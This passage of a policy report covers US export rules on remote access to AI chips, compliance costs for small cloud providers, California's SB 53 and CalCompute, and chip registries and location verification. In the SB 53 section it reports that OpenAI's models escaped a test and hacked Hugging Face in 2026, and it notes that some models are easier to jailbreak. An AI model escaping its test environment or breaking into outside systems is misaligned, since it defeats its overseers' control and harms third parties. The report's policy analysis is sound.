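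No operator ever had to comply with the caps, so there is no evidence of how they would have affected the market. As written, the Diffusion Rule favoured large trusted companies more explicitly than either of the other two instruments.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when someone exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, knowing that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is in one of these places. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, and China is the most important. The bureau decides each application on its merits.

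The seller of the chips needs the licence if it knows about such a customer at the time of sale. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one after that date risk losing access to American chips.

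"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. In 90 days at the usual efficiency, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Such a data centre is small by current standards, and many neoclouds could provide that much computing power to a single customer.

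The low threshold makes it harder to hide a very large run by dividing it up. A Chinese developer that wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 38,000 H100s, and would have to spread them over at least fifty separate data centres to stay below the limit at each one. BIS also counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so joining the fifty sites for one training run might bring them within the rule. But someone would have to notice that the sites were connected, and each operator can see its own customer's orders but may know nothing about the other forty-nine. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only five or six sites, and the developer would have many small providers to choose from.

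#### What a data centre has to check

BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from an embargoed country or Macau. An operator must find out where a customer is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is. It must also ask whether the customer is reselling access, because indirect access counts too, and track how much compute such customers use, which it can do from its billing records.

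The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. This exemption is harder to police because providers do not normally see what a model is for. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese shopping company will have to rely largely on the customer's word that it is training a recommendation system rather than a chatbot.

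A company cannot protect itself by not asking who its customers are, because "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly likely. BIS used a similar standard against Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software. Miller & Chevalier report that Cadence had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias of a Chinese military university already on an export blacklist. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. Few neoclouds could survive a penalty of that size, so a small operator may prefer to turn away any customer whose ownership is unclear.

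Licences for the chips themselves are also starting to require customer checks. In January, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that allows some sales to China if the buyer meets conditions that include using "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

#### The advantage for American companies

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk that chips will go on to China. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, as long as the government receives regular reports on the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly.

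A Malaysian company that wants 2,000 chips to serve Malaysian hospitals must apply for a licence and wait, while Microsoft can equip a data centre nearby and report it afterwards. The exclusion depends on nationality, not size, so it helps CoreWeave as well as Microsoft. But most American companies with data centres in these countries are large, and the local firms that need a licence are among their potential competitors. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that the rule could end South-east Asia's data-centre boom and that Singapore is assessing its effects. American companies still need a licence to rent significant compute abroad to Chinese customers.

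BIS has some reason to worry about newcomers in the region. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a young Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If the suspicions are right, Megaspeed is the kind of new provider that advocates of concentration fear, one that undermines the controls established companies follow. But all of its chips came from Nvidia, so a check there could have stopped the sales however many cloud companies there were. The November rule puts duties on sellers as well as data centres. The duties on sellers are the rule's first safeguard, and they depend on concentration in chip design, which no competition remedy in the cloud market would change.

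The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Companies can object until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS will add up linked sites. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so BIS did not write the rule it has to enforce.

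Enforcement will take staff, because a threshold of 760 chips covers many sites worldwide. Without many inspectors, such a low threshold would mostly affect companies that already intend to obey. Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year, and BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. The team's work would be easier if there were fewer, larger providers.

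#### What remains of the Diffusion Rule, and the gap at home

The November rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule, removing the worldwide tiers, the control on model weights and several exceptions to the licence requirement. BIS kept an exception for manufacturing, and its controls still apply worldwide to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Licensing in the five added countries replaces the middle tier but is much narrower. The American exclusion has no percentage caps, so a hyperscaler that could have put only 7% of its compute in Malaysia under the Diffusion Rule can now put any share there.

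The rules still leave a large gap, because an American provider can apparently rent chips located in the United States to a Chinese company without a licence. BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing, but it still does not treat renting out a chip as an export in itself. The new licence requirement applies only when a chip leaves the United States or when its use changes abroad.

In June 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced a then-untitled bill aimed at that gap. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), it would require American cloud companies to determine whether certain foreign entities are using data centres in the United States to train AI models. This is narrower than the 2024 proposal because its purpose is to identify AI training rather than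 every foreign account. The House has also passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would give BIS power over remote access to chips even if the chips do not move.

### What compliance costs a small provider

If compliance costs every provider the same amount, it takes a larger share of revenue from small providers. Suppose a compliance programme costs $5 million a year. That is 0.005% of revenue for a hyperscaler with $100 billion in cloud revenue, and 2.5% for a neocloud with $200 million. The neocloud would have to raise its prices by about 2.5% to earn the same profit, while the hyperscaler would need almost no increase.

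The November rule creates a more severe version of this problem. Suppose a small data centre rents 760 H100s to Chinese customers at $2 per chip-hour. If the chips are always rented, they bring in about $13 million a year. A $5 million programme would take more than a third of that, not counting the cost of any licensing delays. Most small operators in this position would be better off dropping these customers, who would then turn to a larger provider that can spread the cost, or to one that ignores the rule.

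But this result depends on the assumption that the cost is fixed. If every provider instead spent $200,000 on lawyers and procedures, plus 0.05% of its revenue on the checks themselves, the neocloud would pay $300,000, or 0.15% of its revenue, and the hyperscaler about $50 million, or 0.05%. The small firm's burden, as a share of revenue, would be three times as heavy rather than 500 times.

The cost of identifying customers depends on the kind of cloud business as well as its size. A neocloud that rents whole clusters to forty companies can check each one by hand, and has probably met most of them during contract negotiations. A cloud that lets anyone with a credit card open an account in five minutes needs automatic checks for perhaps millions of people. The 2024 proposal would cost the second kind of business far more because it covers every account. A scheme that applied only above a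 high compute threshold would cost both of them little.

Expertise is harder to scale down, and even large companies get export law wrong. BIS fined the German engineering group Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 after two of its subsidiaries supplied Huawei with products that needed an American licence. BIS blamed this partly on Bosch's small American export-control team, which lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a new rule in 2020. A neocloud with customers in a dozen countries faces similarly difficult rules with far less money. Government guidance and standard forms would reduce the cost of expertise more than lighter checks would.

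### Customer checks in an industry with thousands of firms

Banking is the best available test of whether customer checks need a concentrated market, and it shows that thousands of firms can run them. The United States has more than 4,000 banks and about as many credit unions, all of which must identify their customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A small-town bank with thirty employees has the same basic duties as JPMorgan Chase.

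It is much less clear how well banks' anti-money-laundering checks work. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the world's financial system. That figure does not count the crimes that the checks deter, which nobody can measure, but it is low for a system that banks have spent decades building. Large banks have failed too. In 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. A regulator that relied on five large cloud companies would be exposed to the same kind of failure, and each failure would leave a larger gap in oversight.

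Identifying customers should work better for overseeing frontier AI training than for catching money laundering. Criminals can move money in millions of ordinary-looking payments, whereas a frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and only a few companies in the world can pay for one. It would also need to work better, since a 1% success rate would be useless when a single missed run could matter. The 2024 proposal also covers small accounts, where a hacker might rent a single server under a false name. For those accounts, the banks' record is a better guide to how well identification would work.

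The cost of the banking checks varies widely. In 2020 the GAO estimated that eleven banks had each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018 on complying with the main anti-money-laundering law. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The gap in this share is closer to the threefold gap in the second example above than to the 500-fold gap in the first. However, the sample is small, and bank regulators visit regularly and tell banks what they expect, which cloud companies cannot yet count on.

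WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal by FinCEN to change, among other things, how often banks must collect information about the owners of business accounts. Repeated ownership checks matter for cloud companies too, because the November export rule depends on who a customer's ultimate parent is, and an acquisition can change that suddenly.

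American banking has also become far more concentrated, but compliance costs are unlikely to be the main cause. The country had more than 14,000 commercial banks in the mid-1980s and about 8,000 in 2001. Most of the decline came before October 2001, when Congress passed the law behind today's customer-identification rules, and thousands of banks remain after more than twenty years of those checks. During the earlier decline, banks did have to report large cash transactions, and regulators had begun to enforce that duty seriously. Compliance costs probably gave some small banks one more reason to sell. But hundreds of banks failed in the same period, and states and then Congress lifted restrictions on opening branches across state lines, which led to a wave of mergers.

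## California's SB 53: reporting duties and a public computing cluster in one law

Federal chip rules rely mainly on the companies that sell chips or rent them out. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, instead places duties on the companies that train AI models, wherever they get their computing power. It also includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access to compute. The California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsors in its analysis of the bill: Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, and Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign on AI safety.

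### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A model that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold.

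A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The company decides what to promise, but breaking those promises is against the law. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses.

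All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if somebody is hurt. It also covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes such a disaster more likely.

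The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities or their managers. These protections are broader than the reporting duties because they cover dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including those below 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for warnings. Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of the reporting duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

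The first serious case for SB 53 came in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply and that Scott Wiener, who wrote it as a state senator, calls this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to bring similar cases under the law, because a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer.

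### Who reports and who checks

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that under this approach companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic means of verification and leaves enforcement to journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious Attorney General. The text of the law supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the law does not provide for inspections or require an outside audit. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to build up its capacity for independent assessment.

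President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports from AI developers and from owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting models, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³. Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how powerful it was. The order defined a cluster as machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s.

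With both sets of reports, Commerce could have asked why a developer with access to a huge cluster had not reported a large training run. It could have done the same when the developer owned the cluster, although both reports would then have come from the same company. Cluster reporting also depended on how widely the chips were spread. If five companies had each owned 20,000 H100s, none would have had to report a cluster, though a developer using all 100,000 chips would still have had to report its training run. Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

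The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has stronger powers than California. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

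New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Rule | Who reports | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers, and owners of very large clusters | The Commerce Department, by comparing reports |
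| EU AI Act | Developers | The European Commission, which can test models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | The state reviews reports, and the Attorney General can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, within 72 hours of an incident | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, from 2028 |

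The Illinois audits may also support the California reports. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. But federal law could override the state rules, as KPMG (2026) points out.

Auditors depend on the developer for what they can see and what they can publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

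### What more cloud providers would change

A developer has the same duties under SB 53 whether it rents from one cloud company, rents from twenty or owns its data centres. A competition remedy that created more cloud companies would therefore not release any developer from reporting. But it could make the reports harder to check against billing records, because if a developer used several providers, each would hold only part of the record.

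This check is already weak for the largest developers, however. On Epoch AI's median estimate, Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 30% of their top speed, these could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would use less than 4% of that. Even if Anthropic rented everything from one cloud company, that company could not tell from the bill whether any single model had crossed the threshold. It would have to work out which chips had trained which model, or see Anthropic's own logs. Billing records are more useful against a newcomer that rents just enough chips for one big run, and a more fragmented market would weaken the check most in those cases.

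Outsiders have struggled to tell which models the law covers. Developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other major developers would probably follow soon. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

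SB 53 partly anticipates the problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether someone other than the developer can verify who is covered. Revenue is relatively easy to verify because companies have accountants and file tax returns, but training compute is hard to verify without help from cloud companies or auditors.

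### Why the thresholds catch less

The same disclosure shows that the 10²⁶ threshold is becoming less reliable for identifying the most capable models, since some Claude models trained below it advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only from more compute, IT之家 reports. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, he also clarified that the figures include training after the first run. SB 53 counts that training too, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 are apparently not frontier models under Californian law. Anthropic may still publish safety reports on them, but SB 53 does not require it to. A reply to the comment points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more compute than the threshold.

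Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put different AI tests on one scale to measure progress over several years. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, and would drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months, regardless of how many companies own the world's AI chips.

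Compute is also an imperfect guide to risk at any given moment. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them and found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Growth in computing power has the opposite effect, bringing more models over any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. But raising them would exclude more of the efficiently trained models. A regulator who uses compute alone can reduce one of these errors only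 by making the other worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommended using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has advised lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish thinks this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has criticised a 10²⁵ cutoff, arguing in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that it would impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer ones.

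Sacks is right that a lower threshold brings in developers with less money. A revenue test like California's would mostly solve this problem, since a start-up with $50 million in revenue would be exempt from the expensive duties however much compute it used. The drawback is that a small company could train a dangerous model and have to do little more than publish a basic web page and report incidents. California's legislators accepted this for now, noting that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

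### Compute used after training

Some of a model's ability now comes from how people run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways this happens. A model can use more computing power on each question, by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. Developers can connect it to tools and memory so it works as an agent. They can also compress it to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see it. In Ansari's example, a system that answers in one pass needs 10²⁶ training operations, while another matches it with only 10²⁴ by using more computing power on each answer. The second system would be a hundred times below California's threshold and ten times below the EU's, and neither threshold counts the operations a model performs in use.

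Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. Fifteen can build on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

If regulators relied on cloud companies to watch how customers run models, oversight would depend more on the structure of the cloud market than it does under SB 53. A copy of a finished model runs on so few chips that a developer or customer could easily spread many copies across small providers. Regulators would therefore have to include far more providers than can host frontier training.

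An alternative is to have developers account for all their compute themselves. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log the chip-hours and purpose of every job, whether for research or for serving customers, and publish the totals. They admit that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publishes figures on how it divides its compute and says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its systems. This approach does not need a concentrated cloud market, because a developer's logs can cover both rented and in-house compute, but auditors must be able to tell whether the logs are complete.

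### CalCompute so far

CalCompute is meant to be a publicly owned and hosted cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, with staff to run it and help its users. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan the platform rather than build it. Its 14 unpaid members come from universities, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field. The consortium is to send the Legislature a plan by 1 January 2027 that covers costs, governance and who may use the cluster, and will then disband. This part of the law takes effect only once the Legislature funds it.

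According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, nobody had appointed the consortium by May 2026 because there was no money for it. In August, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports due from agencies, still showed no plan. A non-profit also called CalCompute has been trying to write one, and asked donors for about $13,700, mostly to rent computing power. Its plan could only be advice, because the law gives the task to the consortium.

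California's colleges are looking for their own alternatives to commercial AI. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year for an independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal.

The UC CalCompute Coalition (2026), which supports the cluster, writes that the cluster's purpose is to break the concentration of AI infrastructure, and that academics now run almost none of the large-scale AI projects, compared with 60% a decade ago. A cluster could help those academics a great deal without reducing concentration. Even 10,000 H100s would be less than 1% of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Proposals for a national public cloud are more ambitious.

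### Would a public cluster be easy to supervise?

CalCompute would add another provider of computing power, but SB 53 contains no rules on checking its users or monitoring their computing jobs. A company that trained a frontier model there would have the same duties as anywhere else, while the cluster's operator would have no duties beyond any in the consortium's plan.

In other ways, a public cluster should be easier to supervise than a commercial one. The plan must propose a process for choosing users and projects. If researchers have to apply for time, the operator will know who they are and what they intend to do before they start. Most cloud companies ask for less. A public operator doesn't need to accept doubtful customers to meet sales targets, and it doesn't sell AI models that compete with those of the developers whose jobs it inspects. The state could also write customer checks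 and security standards into the rules before buying any chips.

Public ownership also has weaknesses. The state would be supervising itself, and officials who had fought for the cluster's budget might be reluctant to publicise a failure. University researchers also share accounts, work with visitors and publish what they make, which helps science but makes it harder to keep a dangerous model secret. The non-profit's plan lists how to prevent abuse and what safeguards should apply to users' computing jobs as questions for later work.

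For now, the cluster would probably be too small for any of this to matter much. At $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost nearly $190 million. If the community colleges spent their whole $21 million on one run, it would reach about 10²⁵ operations, which is far below California's threshold but slightly above the EU's and the one Anthropic recommends. As algorithms improve, a modest public cluster could eventually train models that regulators care about, even if it never grows.

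Such a cluster could also help outsiders check developers' claims. The non-profit wants researchers to use it to repeat published experiments and to attack openly available models to find weaknesses. That would add to the independent assessment that Singer and colleagues say California needs. Even with the cluster, though, researchers would need the developer's permission to look inside closed models.

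## Registering and locating AI chips

SB 53 relies on what developers report about their own computing power, and cloud companies' billing records cover only the chips they rent out. A chip registry would record who holds every large stock of advanced AI chips. This would give a government a list of the companies able to host a frontier training run, including developers with their own data centres and small providers that would rather not attract attention.

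### From the factory to scrapping

The chip's designer or the factory would make the first entry in the registry, giving each chip a serial number and reporting who bought it. Every later seller would report the sale and the buyer would confirm it, so a false report by either would leave a mismatch. Owners would also report when they move chips to another site. When a chip breaks or wears out, somebody would have to witness its destruction, because otherwise smugglers would report their chips as scrapped.

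Ansari compares tracking AI chips to the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Serial numbers can be copied, so he mentions identifying chips by tiny manufacturing irregularities, though the method needs more research. Analysts can already search customs data for suspicious flows of chips through third countries.

Spot checks keep the records honest. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks the owner to produce those chips. If a share *d* of the owner's chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

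1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If 1% of a company's chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so an inspector needs about as many checks at a small company as at a large one to get the same assurance. The visits also have to be unannounced because, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

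Most of the risk of diversion arises when chips are sold. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each of them could divert it. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

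A registry is also only as reliable as its identity checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A registry would have recorded those companies as ordinary customers. TSMC is about as concentrated a checkpoint as the industry has, but if the allegations are true, it missed an order several times larger than the estimated number of chips smuggled over two years.

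### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so if *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip, the chip's distance is at most

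c × t / 2.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there gets a reply from one of them in 2 milliseconds. That chip must be within 300 km of the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds. The true distance is usually well below the calculated maximum, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route. With several landmarks, the regulator can narrow the area further.

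An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer by speeding the reply up. A smuggler would therefore have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a machine in Kuala Lumpur that replies in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to prevent this by identifying the chip from its physical behaviour rather than a stored key. They identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

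*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers this method the most promising approach. It is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would need only a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than location verification in any of them. CSET recommends adding a small number of inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

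Estimates of a chip's location are accurate enough for most export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on the subject, gives a median error of about 60 miles (100 km) and says this identifies the country almost perfectly. The country is harder to identify near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China, and half the errors are larger than the median.

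A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a location check, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes, and goods in transit are easy to divert. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The November export rule on rented compute addresses this problem, but it relies on the data centre to identify its customers.

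### What the law requires so far

As of early December 2026, no American law requires a chip registry or location verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check whether exported chips have been illegally diverted. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law soon, but the final text was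 not yet public on 4 December.

Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. If the Act passes this month, the deadline would be December 2027. Companies would have to tell BIS when they cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when someone has tampered with it. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so that requirement might not come until the end of 2030.

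The mechanism could be a location check, but the Act also allows periodic audits or inventories. CSET would accept any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and finds that only delay measurements and physical inspections qualify. If Commerce accepts a company's own inventory instead, its tracking will depend mostly on what owners report.

One clause would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a registry of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory. Even a compulsory registry would omit chips that stay in the United States. Omitting them makes sense for stopping smuggling, but a safety regulator would also want to know about domestic chips, because American developers could train dangerous models on them.

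The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The R Street Institute argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that putting the Act in the defence bill inhibits debate.

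Another fear is that the government could switch chips off remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring them.

### Nvidia as a private regulator

Nvidia has started to track chips without waiting for Congress. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for verifying the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, probably no more than 1% or 2% of the world's AI compute. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia has given no starting date for the requirement. The tool also relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's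 two newest generations of chips.

Before it allocates any chips, Nvidia also asks neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. A neocloud that refuses may get no chips. Nvidia can therefore impose checks on hundreds of small cloud companies, including those in countries where BIS has few inspectors. This partly answers the worry that a market with many providers is impossible to supervise.

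But Nvidia earns its money by selling chips, and it can relax its requirements at any time. It also learns from the customer lists which businesses are growing and how much computing power they want, and it decides which neoclouds get scarce chips. A competition authority that wanted more cloud companies might end up making them all dependent on Nvidia. The location requirement doesn't cover hyperscalers and American neoclouds, which own most of the world's AI compute.

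### Which tools need new chips

Ansari's April 2026 study rates these methods by readiness. "Near term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | New hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, export controls, analysis of trade data, rough monitoring of electricity use | No |
| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by software | No |
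| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant location hardware, counters for operations on the chip, remote off-switches | Mostly yes |
| Speculative | Limits inside the chip on how many others it can link to, training runs that start only when several parties have signed | Probably yes |

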